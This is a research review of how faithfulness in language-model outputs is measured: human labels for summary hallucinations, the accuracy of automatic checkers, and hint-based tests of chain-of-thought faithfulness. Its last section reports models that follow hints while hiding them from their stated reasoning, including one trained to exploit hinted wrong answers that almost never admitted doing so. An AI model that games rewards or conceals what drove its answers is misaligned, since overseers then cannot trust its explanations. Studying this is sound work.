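Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected hard cases on purpose. They took short passages that ten language models had summarized and ran five automatic detectors on the summaries. They then kept the passages whose summaries most often divided the detectors. After they removed confusing passages, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked every span that the passage might not support. A summary with no marked spans was "consistent". The annotators gave each marked span one of three other labels:

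| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | A train is 2 hours 45 minutes late, and the summary makes it almost 3 hours |
| Benign | A clear addition that readers would accept, because common sense, logic or world knowledge supports it | The passage mentions President Biden, and the summary calls him Joe Biden |
| Unwanted | The passage contradicts it, or neither the passage nor world knowledge supports it | Someone ate a pizza, and the summary has them throwing it away |

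At least two people labelled each summary, and most summaries had a third annotator. To compare annotators, Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that the annotator had used in it, with "questionable" counting as worse than "benign". Alpha fell as the borderline labels came into the comparison:

| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent against unwanted | 0.748 |
| Consistent or benign against unwanted | 0.679 |
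| Consistent or benign, against questionable, against unwanted | 0.58 |

The experts' agreement was below 0.8 even on the clear cases. When the "questionable" label was included, agreement was too low for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

These figures probably overstate how well the annotators agreed. They worked alone in a first round, then met in a second to discuss their disagreements, though anyone who felt confident could keep their original label. Alpha was as low as 0 in the first round, and the discussion raised it considerably. Bao and colleagues conclude that even experienced professionals miss hallucinations. The published figures seem likely to come from the second round. If so, they measure agreement after discussion, and a reader working alone would probably do worse.

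Models' results also depend on how borderline labels are counted. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 39% when only unwanted content counted and 66% when questionable and benign content counted too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fourth place to joint seventh under the broader count because about a fifth of its summaries contained benign additions but nothing worse.

Automatic detectors did little better than guessing, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The best, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 58%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45%. The study's design partly explains these low scores, because the researchers chose cases on which five detectors disagreed and then scored the same five. When detectors split three to two, at least two must be wrong. However, three versions of another checker, MiniCheck, played no part in the selection and still scored only 51% to 55%. The scoring also counted questionable content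 as hallucinated, so detectors lost marks on cases that also divided the experts.

### Statements that depend on outside knowledge

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, argue that "questionable" and "benign" are too vague for annotators to apply consistently. Whether a reader would welcome an addition depends on the reader. They replaced the two labels with categories defined by logic, where *D* is the document, *E* is knowledge of the world, *s* is a sentence of the summary, and ⊨ means "implies":

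| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* contains an equivalent of each event, relation and state in *s* |
| Implicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but *D* does not contain all of those equivalents |
| Out-dependent | *D* alone does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do |
| Fabricated | *D* does not contradict *s*, but *D* and *E* together do not imply it |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ not-*s* |
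| Ambiguous | Different readings of the text put *s* in different categories |

A seventh label covers sentences with no factual content, such as an offer to tell the user more.

One document reports that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament. An annotator who follows golf would see a paraphrase, while others would have to look up what the jacket means. Under the new scheme, both should choose "out-dependent", because the label no longer depends on what the annotator knows.

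Ding and colleagues applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, using FaithBench's documents and adding summaries by newer models. Two graduate students labelled the sentences and reviewed each other's work. They had to give a web address for any outside knowledge they relied on. About 74% of the sentences were supported, 15% were fabricated or contradicted the document, and 9% were out-dependent. Fewer than 1% were ambiguous. In GPT-5's summaries, about 6% of sentences were unfaithful, while 16% were borderline, meaning out-dependent or ambiguous.

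Ding and colleagues also listed FaithBench labels that they considered wrong. One passage describes a shortlist in the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary dates the shortlist to 2014. All of FaithBench's annotators had marked this as consistent. The researchers changed the label to out-dependent because the passage does not state which year was the 46th. The annotators had received written instructions not to confuse "faithful" with "factual", but apparently none of them noticed that the year was missing.

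The other example is less convincing. A passage reports Turkey's claim that a jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and a summary says the jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators unanimously called this unwanted. Ding and colleagues relabelled it as ambiguous because "its" could have more than one meaning. The original label seems better, since Turkey would have had little reason to order a jet out of Syria's airspace, and the passage goes on to give Russia's claim that the jet was in Syrian airspace as the opposing account.

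Both examples show a limit of agreement statistics. FaithBench's annotators were unanimous each time, so their labels would count as successes under kappa and alpha, yet Ding and colleagues judged both labels wrong. The annotators had disagreed on two other sentences whose labels Ding and colleagues corrected. Two of three annotators had called one sentence questionable. The other sentence, about a golfer's two holes-in-one, had four annotators, of whom one chose benign and two chose questionable. Ding and colleagues chose fabricated.

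Ding and colleagues report no kappa or alpha for their labels. Their definitions are clearer than FaithBench's, but without such a figure we can't tell whether independent annotators would apply them more consistently. The definitions count knowledge of language as part of the document but not knowledge of the world, and it is often unclear which of the two a reader is using. For example, knowing that a trawler is a fishing boat could count as knowing a word or knowing a fact about boats.

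### Letting annotators mark ambiguity

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, let annotators label a summary as ambiguous instead of faithful or unfaithful. They define a summary as ambiguous if it has more than one correct interpretation given the document, and these lead to opposite judgements of its faithfulness. A vague phrase that is faithful on every reading does not count as ambiguous.

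In one of their examples, a summary says that Angela Merkel spoke after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article supports this sentence if readers take Brexit as a separate event, but not if they take it as a second subject of Trump's comments.

Professional linguists applied this definition to 770 sentences from meeting summaries and marked 131, or 17%, as ambiguous. Koupaee and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.73 for agreement on whether a sentence is ambiguous in the final dataset, in which two experts had reviewed each decision. People can apparently agree fairly well, then, that a sentence has no single right label. When the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences, the automatic evaluators they tested matched the remaining human labels more closely.

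The 17% is far above the less than 1% that Ding and colleagues reported. The two studies used different texts and also defined "ambiguous" differently. Koupaee and colleagues include sentences that rest on an unstated inference or move a fact into a different context. Only 29% of their ambiguous sentences, or about 5% of all sentences, were ambiguous in the ordinary sense of having more than one meaning.

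In another of their examples, a document reports that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary adds that they "jumped in". Koupaee and colleagues treat this as ambiguous because it requires an inference. Under Ding and colleagues' definitions it would presumably count as fabricated, since parents can rescue a child from a pit without jumping into it. Two careful annotators could therefore apply different schemes correctly and disagree about this sentence.

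### Labels for whole summaries

Many benchmarks have just one human label for each summary. Under the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators follow that rule or accept summaries that are mostly right.

Five open-weight language models judged each sentence separately, scoring it 1 if faithful and 0 if unfaithful. The sentence scores were then combined by taking either their minimum or their mean. A summary with scores of 1, 0 and 1 has a minimum of 0, which is the strict verdict, and a mean of 0.67. If annotators are strict, their labels should correlate better with the minimum.

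Errors by the judges could distort the results of this test, because one false alarm reduces the minimum to 0 but changes the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many errors the test could tolerate. They labelled 492 sentences themselves, checked the judges against those labels, and found that every judge's errors were within the limit.

The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges on two of the four benchmarks, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. The gap was clearest on HaluEval, where the most accurate judge's correlation was 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum.

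This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as HaluEval's annotator. If that is right, the clearest result, which comes from HaluEval, does not show how people label summaries. On AggreFact-Other, more than half of the units that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand were unclear fragments. Only 4% of the summaries had both supported and unsupported sentences, and only such summaries can be used to distinguish the two rules. The remaining evidence comes from the two benchmarks with divided results, although a simulation showed that a small gap does not rule out a large bias.

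Their manual reviews are more persuasive. They took summaries that the benchmark labelled faithful but all five judges had flagged, and read the flagged sentences. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, 15 of 23 were real errors. Such summaries made up only 2% and 7% of those labelled faithful, but the method would miss any error that even one judge overlooked.

Sentences that people label "faithful" can also contain unfaithful claims. Zhang and colleagues took two datasets of sentences labelled by people and split each sentence into about five smaller claims. In 14% of the "faithful" sentences in one dataset and 10% in the other, all five judges rejected at least one claim. The researchers checked ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed errors in four and five of them, respectively. These small samples suggest that roughly one "faithful" sentence in 20 contains a real error. One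 sentence gave a council resolution's number as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another described a vote as unanimous where the source had only "the ayes have it".

Annotators who simply miss errors would also produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues call averaging. Suppose an annotator applies the strict rule and notices each error 60% of the time. They would call a summary with one error faithful 40% of the time, but a summary with three errors only 6% of the time. The annotator would seem to be rewarding summaries that are mostly right, despite never knowingly excusing an error. The wrong resolution number looks like a missed error, while "unanimous" could be either an oversight or a deliberate allowance.

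### Which disagreements a guideline can remove

Disagreements about background knowledge are the easiest to reduce with better instructions. Researchers can tell annotators to consider only what the document implies, and give them a separate label for sentences that need outside information. Having to supply a web address also makes annotators notice when they are relying on outside facts. This would probably have caught the Booker Prize date. It would not help annotators who cannot understand the document itself. In FaithBench's pilot, some passages required knowledge of European sports terms that the annotators lacked, so Bao and colleagues removed those passages.

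A guideline can also settle many disputes about inference if it specifies which inferences are permitted. It could allow rounding, such as "almost 3 hours" for 2 hours 45 minutes, and forbid invented actions, such as jumping into a pit. Other inferences are harder to write rules for. One FaithBench passage gives figures for the students at the University of Mississippi, including that 23% belong to minorities, and a summary concludes that the student body is diverse. Bao and colleagues call this benign, but how varied a student body must be to count as diverse is a matter of opinion.

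Disagreement over ambiguous text is different because it comes from the text, and both annotators may be right. Clearer instructions cannot remove the ambiguity in the sentence about Merkel, but they can let annotators record both readings, which is more informative than a majority vote.

Careless errors need a better procedure, because an annotator who overlooks a wrong digit already knows the rule. FaithBench's annotation tool highlighted the sentences in the passage closest in meaning to a selected span, and its second round let annotators see what others had found. Requiring a label for each sentence or claim should also help, since annotators then have to look at every one.

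None of these studies measures how much disagreement comes from each cause. The large rise in agreement after FaithBench's discussions suggests that much of the disagreement arose because annotators missed errors, since people readily change their minds once someone points out an error. Some annotators may also have given way to confident colleagues.

Higher agreement is not always an improvement. A rule that every addition is unfaithful would be easy to follow, but it would class additions such as "Joe Biden" as hallucinations. Each guideline uses one of several reasonable definitions of source faithfulness, and a score based on it is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

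### Labels for reasoning faithfulness

Annotators of reasoning faithfulness have a more basic problem, because they can read the explanation but cannot see the computation it is supposed to describe. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that human judgements of whether a chain of thought is faithful "may be methodologically unsound". Their reason is that a model's answer results from interactions among billions of parameters, and nobody can yet trace how these produce it. They offer a short argument, not an experiment, but it agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that human ratings measure only plausibility.

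Researchers collect such labels anyway. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, annotators see a text, the model's verdict and some highlighted words. They then rate from 1 to 5 how accurately the highlights reflect "what likely influenced the model's prediction". Annotators can only guess at this, most likely by considering which words would have influenced a person.

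In *SpatialChain* (2026), six annotators rated the "reasoning faithfulness" of models that answered questions about images. They compared the reasoning with the image, so they were in effect judging faithfulness to a source. Agreement between annotators was 0.443, and an LLM judge agreed with individual annotators slightly better, at 0.488. The paper treats human agreement as the ceiling for any rater. That may be reasonable for judging whether the reasoning matches the image, but neither figure can show whether the written reasoning matches how the model reached its answer.

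People can sometimes judge where an answer came from, as the annotators in Abbas and colleagues' study did. But the researchers could score those judgements only because the altered passages gave them an independent record of each answer's origin. Without such a record, more annotators or a higher kappa would not show whether the judgements were correct. Three doctors could all agree that chest pain explained a model's diagnosis of heart disease even if the model had relied entirely on the patient's age. Someone who doubts the Booker Prize label can look for the year in the passage, but the doctors have nothing similar to check.

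## How reliable the automatic checkers of source faithfulness are

The best automatic checkers of source faithfulness now score about 80% against human labels, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. They include entailment checkers, question-answering checkers and LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score another model's output.

Researchers usually report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported texts accepted + share of unsupported texts flagged)

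In many datasets, the sources support most of the texts, so a checker that accepted every text could have high ordinary accuracy but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses an example to compare entailment with question answering. The source is "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks." If we add a second sentence to the summary, "Supporters were thrilled", it contains one error and one correct paraphrase.

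### Entailment checkers

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. These models do well on the pairs of short sentences used to train them, but they did badly when first applied to summaries. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) reports that one scored 51.5% on sentences from news summaries, barely better than guessing.

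To solve this, they trained a checker, FactCC, on artificial errors. They took sentences from news articles, which the articles support by definition, and had a program corrupt them by negating a verb or swapping a name, number or pronoun for another. They also translated sentences into another language and back to create correct paraphrases. This gave them about a million examples without human labelling. FactCC scored 74.2% on the same test, but it was much weaker on errors unlike those it had learned from. When other researchers later tested it on six datasets, it averaged 62.8%.

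Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, showed that ordinary entailment models could work if they compared one sentence at a time. In their example, a model that read a whole document and a whole summary gave a 0.91 probability that the document implied the summary, although the last sentence of the summary had no support. No single sentence of the document gave that last sentence a score above 0.04. Their method has four steps:

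1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Score every pair of a source sentence and a summary sentence for entailment.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest score from any source sentence.
4. Average these scores over the summary.

For the basketball example, the scores might be as follows. The first column comes from Fabbri and colleagues, and the second is invented.

| Source sentence | "The Knicks beat the Bucks" | "Supporters were thrilled" |
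|---|---|---|
| "The Knicks beat the Rockets" | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "The fans were excited" | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Highest score | 0.08 | 0.95 |

The summary scores (0.08 + 0.95) ÷ 2, or about 0.52. The 0.08 reflects the error, but averaging partly hides it. In an example from Laban and colleagues, the three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Whether a checker flags such a summary depends on the threshold, which Laban and colleagues chose separately for each dataset.

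A second version adds a small trained layer that uses all of a summary sentence's scores instead of only the highest. It averaged 74.4% on the six datasets, compared with 72.1% for the simple version.

Later checkers combine entailment with training for the task. *AlignScore* (2023) fine-tuned a small language model on 4.7 million examples from various tasks. *MiniCheck* (2024) used far fewer examples, but designed them to require reasoning across sentences. GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that support a fact only in combination, then wrote a document that included both. Removing one sentence produced a very similar document that no longer supported the fact. Trained on 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, a model with 770 million parameters came close to GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost.

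Some recent checkers avoid averaging. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes one that splits an output into small claims and compares each with source excerpts of several lengths. If it finds with high confidence that the source contradicts even one claim, it flags the whole output. It would presumably flag the summary about the Bucks no matter how many correct sentences followed.

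### Question-answering checkers

If a summary is faithful, the same question should have the same answer in the summary and in the source. As *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) explains, two early checkers, FEQA and QAGS, both rely on this idea. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), who introduced QAGS in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, do it as follows:

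1. Pick out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. Have a model write questions that these phrases would answer, and keep the 20 most probable.
3. Have a second model answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. Score how many words the two answers share, and average over the questions.

The word-overlap score is called F1:

F1 = 2 × number of shared words ÷ total number of words in both answers

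Three questions about the basketball summary show how this can work and fail. Words such as "the" do not count.

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the Knicks beat? | the Bucks | the Rockets | 0 |
| Who beat the Bucks? | the Knicks | no answer | 0 |
| Who was thrilled? | supporters | the fans | 0 |

The summary scores zero. The first two zeros are correct, but the third is a false alarm because "supporters" and "fans" mean the same thing. The second question could also be scored wrongly. If the answering model guesses "the Knicks" instead of declining to answer, F1 is 1 and the false sentence gets credit.

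F1 can also give credit for a wrong name. One summary that Wang and colleagues examined called an attacker Faisal Khan, while the article called him Usman Khan. The two answers share one word out of two, so they score 0.5. When the question was where some birds were found, the answers "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" scored zero, although both were right.

Wang and colleagues checked 400 of these comparisons by hand. The question made no sense in 8.75% of them, and in 8% both answers were correct but F1 failed to match them. The most common problem, in 32.5% of cases, was that the model incorrectly answered a question that was answerable from the article.

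Fabbri and colleagues tried different models for each step of such a checker. Replacing exact word matching with a trained measure of whether two answers mean the same thing raised balanced accuracy from 68.4% to 77.5%. Giving zero to any question the source could not answer also helped. Without that rule, balanced accuracy was 72.1%.

More fluent questions did not always work better. One summary said that Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. For the fluent model-generated question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", the answer from the article was "he shouldn't have been in the squad". This answer is reasonable but scored only 0.30 against "Andros Townsend's call-up". A clumsier question that copied more of the summary's wording got the answer "Townsend's call-up" and scored 1.00.

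### LLM judges

A prompt for an LLM judge contains the source, the text to check, an instruction to decide whether the source supports it, and a format for the reply. If the judge replies with 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful, as Zhang and colleagues' judges did, researchers can also turn the probabilities of these two replies into a score:

score = P(1) ÷ (P(1) + P(0))

Suppose that for "The Knicks beat the Bucks" a judge gives "1" a probability of 0.03 and "0" a probability of 0.96. The score is 0.03 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.03. If "Supporters were thrilled" scores 0.97, the strict rule takes the lower of the two, and the summary fails. The table compares this judge with the other checkers, using an invented result for MiniCheck:

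| Checker | "The Knicks beat the Bucks" | "Supporters were thrilled" | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simple version | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| QAGS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniCheck, strict rule | 0.04 | 0.96 | Unsupported |
| LLM judge, strict rule | 0.03 | 0.97 | Unfaithful |

LLM judges handle paraphrase well, but their verdicts can depend on what they learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, gave GPT-4o-mini articles rewritten to contain a false claim, with two summaries of each: one that repeated the false claim, and was therefore supported by the article, and one that was true but unsupported. The judge scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. A judge with this bias partly measures factuality instead of faithfulness. The bias was rare in this test,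 but it would matter most for sources that contain myths or very recent facts.

The wording of the prompt can also affect a checker's accuracy. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a model that answers set questions with probabilities instead of writing text. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved passages, Jev had a 79% chance of ranking an unfaithful answer as more likely to be unfaithful than a faithful one when asked a general question, and an 88% chance when asked about faithfulness. On two other datasets, the wording made almost no difference.

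Koupaee and colleagues report that LLM judges often miss errors in fluent summaries, but can often find and correctly explain them once told that the summary is unfaithful. The researchers therefore had several copies of a model debate each summary. Half were assigned the initial view that it was faithful and half the opposite view, and other copies settled any remaining disagreement. This method caught more errors than a single judge did.

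The debate also shows that a judge can write reasons for a verdict that someone else chose. Its explanation of its own verdict could also be an argument constructed afterwards, so, like any other explanation, it may not be faithful to the reasoning that produced the verdict.

### Accuracy against human labels

Researchers compare checkers on collections of datasets in which people have labelled texts as supported or unsupported. Examples are TRUE (Honovich and colleagues, 2022) and SummaC's six datasets. QAFactEval scored 77.8% on a slightly relabelled version of the SummaC datasets. The older checkers did much worse on LLM-AggreFact, a 2024 collection that MiniCheck's developers built mostly from the output of large language models.

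LLM-AggreFact originally had ten datasets and later gained an eleventh, RAGTruth. The newer averages in the table below are recalculated without RAGTruth, using the published scores for each dataset, so that they are comparable with the older ones.

| Checker | Type | Average balanced accuracy, ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| T5 model by Honovich and colleagues (2022) | Entailment | 61.0% |
| SummaC, trained version (2021) | Entailment | 62.1% |
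| QAFactEval (2021) | Question answering | 66.5% |
| SummaC, simple version (2021) | Entailment | 67.9% |
| AlignScore (2023) | Trained checker | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck (2024) | Trained checker | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 (tested in 2024) | LLM judge | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-32B (tested in 2025) | General language model | 76.7% |
| nimble-v4-max (2026) | Model that answers set questions | 78.4% |
| GauntletScore (2026) | Combination of three models | 78.7% |

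The trained version of SummaC beat the simple version on SummaC's own benchmark but scored almost six points lower than it on LLM-AggreFact. LLM-AggreFact uses one fixed threshold for all datasets, which may explain some of the drop. The trained version was also trained on FactCC's artificial errors, and what it learned from them may not have carried over to newer text.

*HalluGuard* (2025) reports that Qwen3-32B averaged 77.6% across all eleven datasets. The two most recent results come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Its system puts questions about each part of a claim to two commercial models, and consults a third unless both confidently find the claim supported. It counts a contradiction only when two models agree on it. The system scored 79.5% across all eleven datasets (95% confidence interval 78.5% to 80.5%), essentially tied with nimble-v4-max.

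Hobbs and Hinson's company sells GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test and released its predictions. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore scored 80.0%. Their third model, a leading general-purpose model that they do not name, scored 79.6% by itself with one prompt, which is not a significant difference. On the ten original datasets, the best result has improved by only three to four points since GPT-4's in 2024, while language models have improved greatly at most other tasks.

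GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, an average near 80% that still leaves many errors. On RAGTruth its balanced accuracy was higher, at 87.8%, but about two thirds of its warnings were false alarms according to the human labels. That dataset has 15,102 supported claims and only 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore wrongly flagged about 2,280 of the supported claims and correctly flagged about 1,150 of the unsupported ones.

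Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can also give very different pictures of a system. If a system's true error rate is *e*, a checker will report:

reported error rate = *e* × share of unsupported texts flagged + (1 − *e*) × share of supported texts flagged

If 10% of a system's sentences are unsupported by its sources, two checkers that each have a balanced accuracy of 80% can report different error rates. A lenient checker that flags 70% of the unsupported sentences and 10% of the supported ones will report an error rate of 16%. A strict checker that flags 90% of the unsupported sentences and 30% of the supported ones will report 36%.

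*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found this kind of discrepancy in practice. On a set of interview summaries, GPT-4-Turbo and a version of MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points and MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2. On 5 of 14 datasets, GPT-4-Turbo and another leading checker agreed on fewer than half of the sentences that either one flagged.

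The checkers were more reliable at comparing systems. GPT-4-Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems that Godbole and Jia tested, but its only mistakes were about whether the two differed significantly. When people had found one system significantly better, none of the checkers ranked the other higher. Godbole and Jia recommend checking any metric against human labels for the kind of text it will score.

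### What the checkers get wrong

A checker may need to combine several sentences from a source to judge whether it supports a claim. In an example from the MiniCheck paper, a television host says that airlines blame delays on the weather and labour problems, and a guest replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines". A summary says that airlines call both factors beyond their control "but experts disagree", though the guest disagrees only about labour. To catch the error, a checker has to combine the host's remark with the guest's reply and treat the summary as making two claims. A method that compares single sentences cannot combine the two remarks.

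Long sources make this worse, because many checkers can read only a few hundred words at once. They split the source into chunks and accept a claim if any chunk supports it. Godbole and Jia ran the same checker on long documents with and without splitting them into chunks of about 500 tokens. When a claim drew on words from different chunks, splitting changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. Newer models that can read the whole source avoid this problem. GauntletScore's accuracy still fell from 81% on documents under 200 words to 77% on those of 800 or more, although the mix of datasets also changed with length.

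Automatic checkers make mistakes with numbers and negation, both accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones. Abbas and colleagues tested an entailment checker with altered dates and found that it can miss a wrong year. GauntletScore's rule for comparing the numbers in a claim with those in the source caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. Ramprasad and Wallace took a sentence about someone who "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day and reworded it to say that the person "did not realize" it was not on that day. Rewordings like this often lowered the scores from MiniCheck and another trained checker, even though the meaning stayed the same.

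Many checkers also rely too much on shared words. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by how many of their two-word phrases appeared in the source. Among summaries and long answers that copied heavily, checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims. They also rejected many supported claims that were worded differently from the source.

These weaknesses can be exploited. Ramprasad and Wallace added a random sentence from the source to summaries that contained errors, and this raised most checkers' scores at least as much as correcting the errors would. SummaC's formula shows how this can happen. If the basketball summary also included "The fans were excited", copied from the source, that sentence might score 0.99 and raise the average from 0.52 to 0.67, even though the error about the Bucks would remain. GPT-4o-mini was much less sensitive to such additions.

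Benchmarks may also contain easier errors than current models make. Kryściński and colleagues chose FactCC's artificial errors to match the wrong names, numbers and pronouns that were common in 2019. Even in LLM-AggreFact, two of the datasets contain output from older summarizers, and the rest of the original collection dates from 2024 or earlier. FaithBench's hard cases, on which detectors do barely better than chance, also come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

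Checker reliability matters when people use checkers to compare new models. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from the company Vectara, which uses an automatic checker to measure hallucination rates. In October 2026, the newest models from four leading developers had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The newer models may add more unsupported content, but they may also paraphrase more, and the checker may penalize them for it.

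### How noisy labels limit the scores

Errors in human labels limit how high a benchmark score can go. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are supported and 100 are not, and that annotators mislabel 5% of each group. They will label 140 claims unsupported: 95 correctly and 45 by mistake. Of those 140, a perfect checker would flag only the 95, so its measured catch rate would be 68%. It would accept 855 of the 860 claims labelled supported, or 99%. Its balanced accuracy would be 84%.

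A checker's score depends heavily on which kind of mistake the annotators make. If they instead missed 40 of the 100 unsupported claims and made no other errors, a perfect checker would still score 98%. Labeling supported claims as unsupported lowers the score more. Unsupported claims are rare, so a few of these mistakes make up a large share of the claims labeled unsupported.

ExpertQA, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, may be affected by noise of this kind. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on it in 2024, and the six leading published systems scored between 59.0% and 60.6% in November 2026, while scores on most of the other datasets rose. It would be surprising if better models had gained almost nothing on ExpertQA only because its claims are very hard to judge, though that is possible. The checker QAGS also looked worse where the human labels were less consistent. Its correlation with the labels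 was 0.55 on a set of summaries where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51, and 0.17 on a set where alpha was 0.34.

Noisy labels can also rank a worse checker above a better one. Zhang and colleagues point out that if annotators accept summaries that are mostly right, a checker that does the same will agree with them more than a strict one. The lenient checker could even outscore a perfect one. A gap of one or two points between leading checkers is therefore weak evidence that one is better at detecting unsupported text.

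Better training, longer inputs and cleaner labels could fix many of these problems, but they would not make the checkers measure reasoning faithfulness. Even a perfect checker would compare only the document and the claim, with no information about how the model produced the claim.

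## Whether tests of stated reasoning reach the model's computation

Researchers have to run a model more than once to test whether its chain of thought matches the computation behind its answer. They may add a hint to the question, damage the reasoning text or alter the model itself, then check whether the answer changes as it would if the reasoning were accurate. Some of these tests get closer to the computation than others. The hint test, the best known, still requires a person or program to interpret the reasoning.

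### The hint test

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to models' prompts, such as an answer from a supposed expert or worked examples whose answers followed a pattern. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned them. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Their test has four steps:

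1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor chose it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Have another language model read the chain of thought and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

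Chen and colleagues also corrected for answers that would have switched by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training on hard mathematics and coding problems raised the scores at first, but they levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing hinted wrong answers. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

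Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed to write out any reasoning. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* describes a later test of 11 models. The models often followed simple hints without admitting it, but they followed hints that required calculation hardly more often than the baseline. This fits METR's results with clues that took several steps to decipher. A low score on the hint test is therefore weak evidence about reasoning on problems that a model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning.

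### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested the fourth step by giving the same 10,276 chains of thought to three classifiers. The texts came from 12 open-weight models, and in every case the model had switched to a hinted wrong answer. The classifiers gave three different faithfulness rates:

- 74.4% from 38 search patterns that look for phrases such as "the professor suggested"
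- 82.6% from the same patterns followed by a majority vote of three language models on the cases that the patterns missed
- 69.7% from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer

Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82% for the patterns alone, so the 74.4% may be a mistake. The difference between the other two classifiers does not depend on that figure, and it varies greatly with the hint:

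| Hint | Patterns and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suggests an answer | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model appears to have given the answer earlier | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata contains the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Leaked grading code contains the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| The model has unauthorized access to the answer | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

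When someone suggested an answer, the two classifiers agreed little more than chance would predict. The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the patterns and vote but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

Young attributes most of the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then analyses some chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The search patterns classify this reasoning as faithful because it mentions the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 classifies it as unfaithful because the analysis appears independent and the hint does not appear to be a reason for the answer.

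Young finds both readings defensible, but the experiment provides information that neither classifier uses properly. The model chose a different answer without the hint, so the hint very probably influenced it. The reasoning mentions the hint but misdescribes its role, which makes "unfaithful" the better label. Claude Sonnet 4 reaches that label for a bad reason, because if the model had worked out B independently, its account would be accurate and the reasoning faithful.

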